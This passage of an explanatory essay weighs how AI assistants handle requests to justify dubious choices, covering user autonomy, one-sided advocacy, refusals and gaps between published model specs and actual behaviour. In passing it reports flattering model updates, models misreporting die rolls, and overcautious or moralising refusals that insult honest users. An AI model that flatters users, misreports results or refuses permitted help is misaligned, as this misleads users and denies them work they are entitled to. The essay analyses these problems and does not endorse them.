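A developer could go further and have the assistant challenge people by default, though the evidence for this is mixed. In a 2023 experiment with 204 people, Valdemar Danry and colleagues compared an AI that explained why a statement was logically flawed with one that turned the explanation into a question. Participants were better at spotting flawed statements when the AI asked questions. This supports the idea that questions make people think, but the statements had a right answer and participants had no reason to prefer the wrong one.

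Constantly challenging users may also backfire. In the three-week experiment analysed in *LLMs as Oracles*, users of the challenging chatbot increasingly asked it for verdicts, even though challenging people is meant to make them rely on verdicts less.

Forethought reports that leading models didn't raise the considerations it cares about as often as it would have liked, but warns that an assistant that raises them too readily becomes annoying or seems to push an agenda. Its draft has to rely on judgment to balance these concerns. Models follow firm instructions more easily, as the bans on misreporting die rolls showed, but "challenge the user when the user needs it" can't be made that firm.

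### Is it the user's decision to make?

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that the company puts users' autonomy ahead of having its models judge what is moral. This is sensible because hundreds of millions of people who disagree about religion, money and family use the same product, and few chose it for moral guidance. A company that trained its own answers to private questions into an assistant would also have an influence on ordinary life that no priest or newspaper columnist has had.

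The argument is convincing for decisions that mainly affect the person making them, such as leaving a secure job to paint. It is weaker for the designer, because the money belongs to someone else. Respecting the designer's right to make their own decisions doesn't settle whether they may decide what happens to the client's money. An assistant can still point out the client's interest and leave the decision to the designer. Stating a fact the user left out is not paternalism in OpenAI's sense, since OpenAI allows GPT to raise "relevant information" and "overlooked consequences".

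People also have honest uses for one-sided arguments. Lawyers write them for a living, and a tenant disputing a deposit needs the best case for their side. The designer may have a fair claim to payment for the extra revisions but be too timid to make it. A rule against one-sided help would most hurt people like this, who have a good case but argue it badly. However, the other side normally gets to hear an advocate's argument and answer it. The landlord can reply to the tenant's letter, whereas the client never hears the designer's reasons for keeping quiet. As a rough test, an assistant could help more freely with arguments the user intends to put to the other side.

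Some people who ask for a justification need one. A woman who has cared for her father for six years and wants a week's holiday may ask for reasons why it isn't selfish, and an assistant should give her some. Pushing back would hurt her, and models' verdicts on such people can already be harsh. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test, adding an expression of guilt shifted verdicts towards blaming the narrator. An assistant therefore can't treat the search for a justification as a sign of wrongdoing, and has to consider what the person plans to do and who would be worse off. In this case, somebody else can look after her father for a week.

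If Claude or ChatGPT argues back, the designer can open another assistant, or download an open-weight model and instruct it to agree. The first assistant then has no chance to mention the client, and the second may be worse. This is a serious objection to flat refusals, which give people a reason to leave without giving them anything to consider. It has less force against a reply that provides the arguments along with the client's view, since the designer will have read both before deciding whether to switch. Some people also won't bother to switch over a small matter, though finding out how many do would take data other than satisfaction ratings.

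Assistants can produce reasons easily, which is an argument for more resistance. A friend supplies an excuse once, perhaps reluctantly, but an assistant does it for anyone who asks, so its developer is in effect setting a policy for every designer with a duplicate payment. If even a small share of them keep the money because of the assistant's arguments, many clients lose out, and they can't complain to the developer because they don't know about the conversations. OpenAI had to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after a change that looked harmless in testing reached all its users at once.

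Scale magnifies the mistake of being too suspicious just as much. A policy of suspicion would insult very many honest people and add to the worries of those who already feel too guilty. It would also spread one company's view of petty obligations to everyone. Scale is a reason to choose the reply carefully, as Anthropic's exercise of imagining all the senders requires, but it doesn't by itself favour refusing. The reason for some resistance is that the people harmed are not in the conversation to object, while users who find the assistant annoying can complain, and do.

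### Rules on paper and replies in practice

Published rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts written to probe the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used language models as judges. It mainly checked whether each developer's models followed that developer's guidelines, with the developer's own model as judge. This should favour the models being tested, but *SpecEval* still found significant and consistent gaps between the guidelines and the models' behaviour. Newer models may do better, and the judge models make mistakes.

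Rules about grey-area requests are especially hard to check. A tester can count how often a model gives bomb-making instructions, but two careful people may disagree about whether a reply to the designer pushed back politely or moralised. A developer can also more easily believe that its model follows a rule when the rule is vague. More examples of difficult cases, which Mowshowitz found missing from the new Spec, would help testers as well as models.

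Users of the same company's assistant don't all get the same behaviour either. On the day OpenAI published the revised Spec, it also updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The change applied to people on the Free and Go plans or not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers kept their existing main GPT-6 model, and the change applied only to the model ChatGPT can switch to after they reach their message limit.
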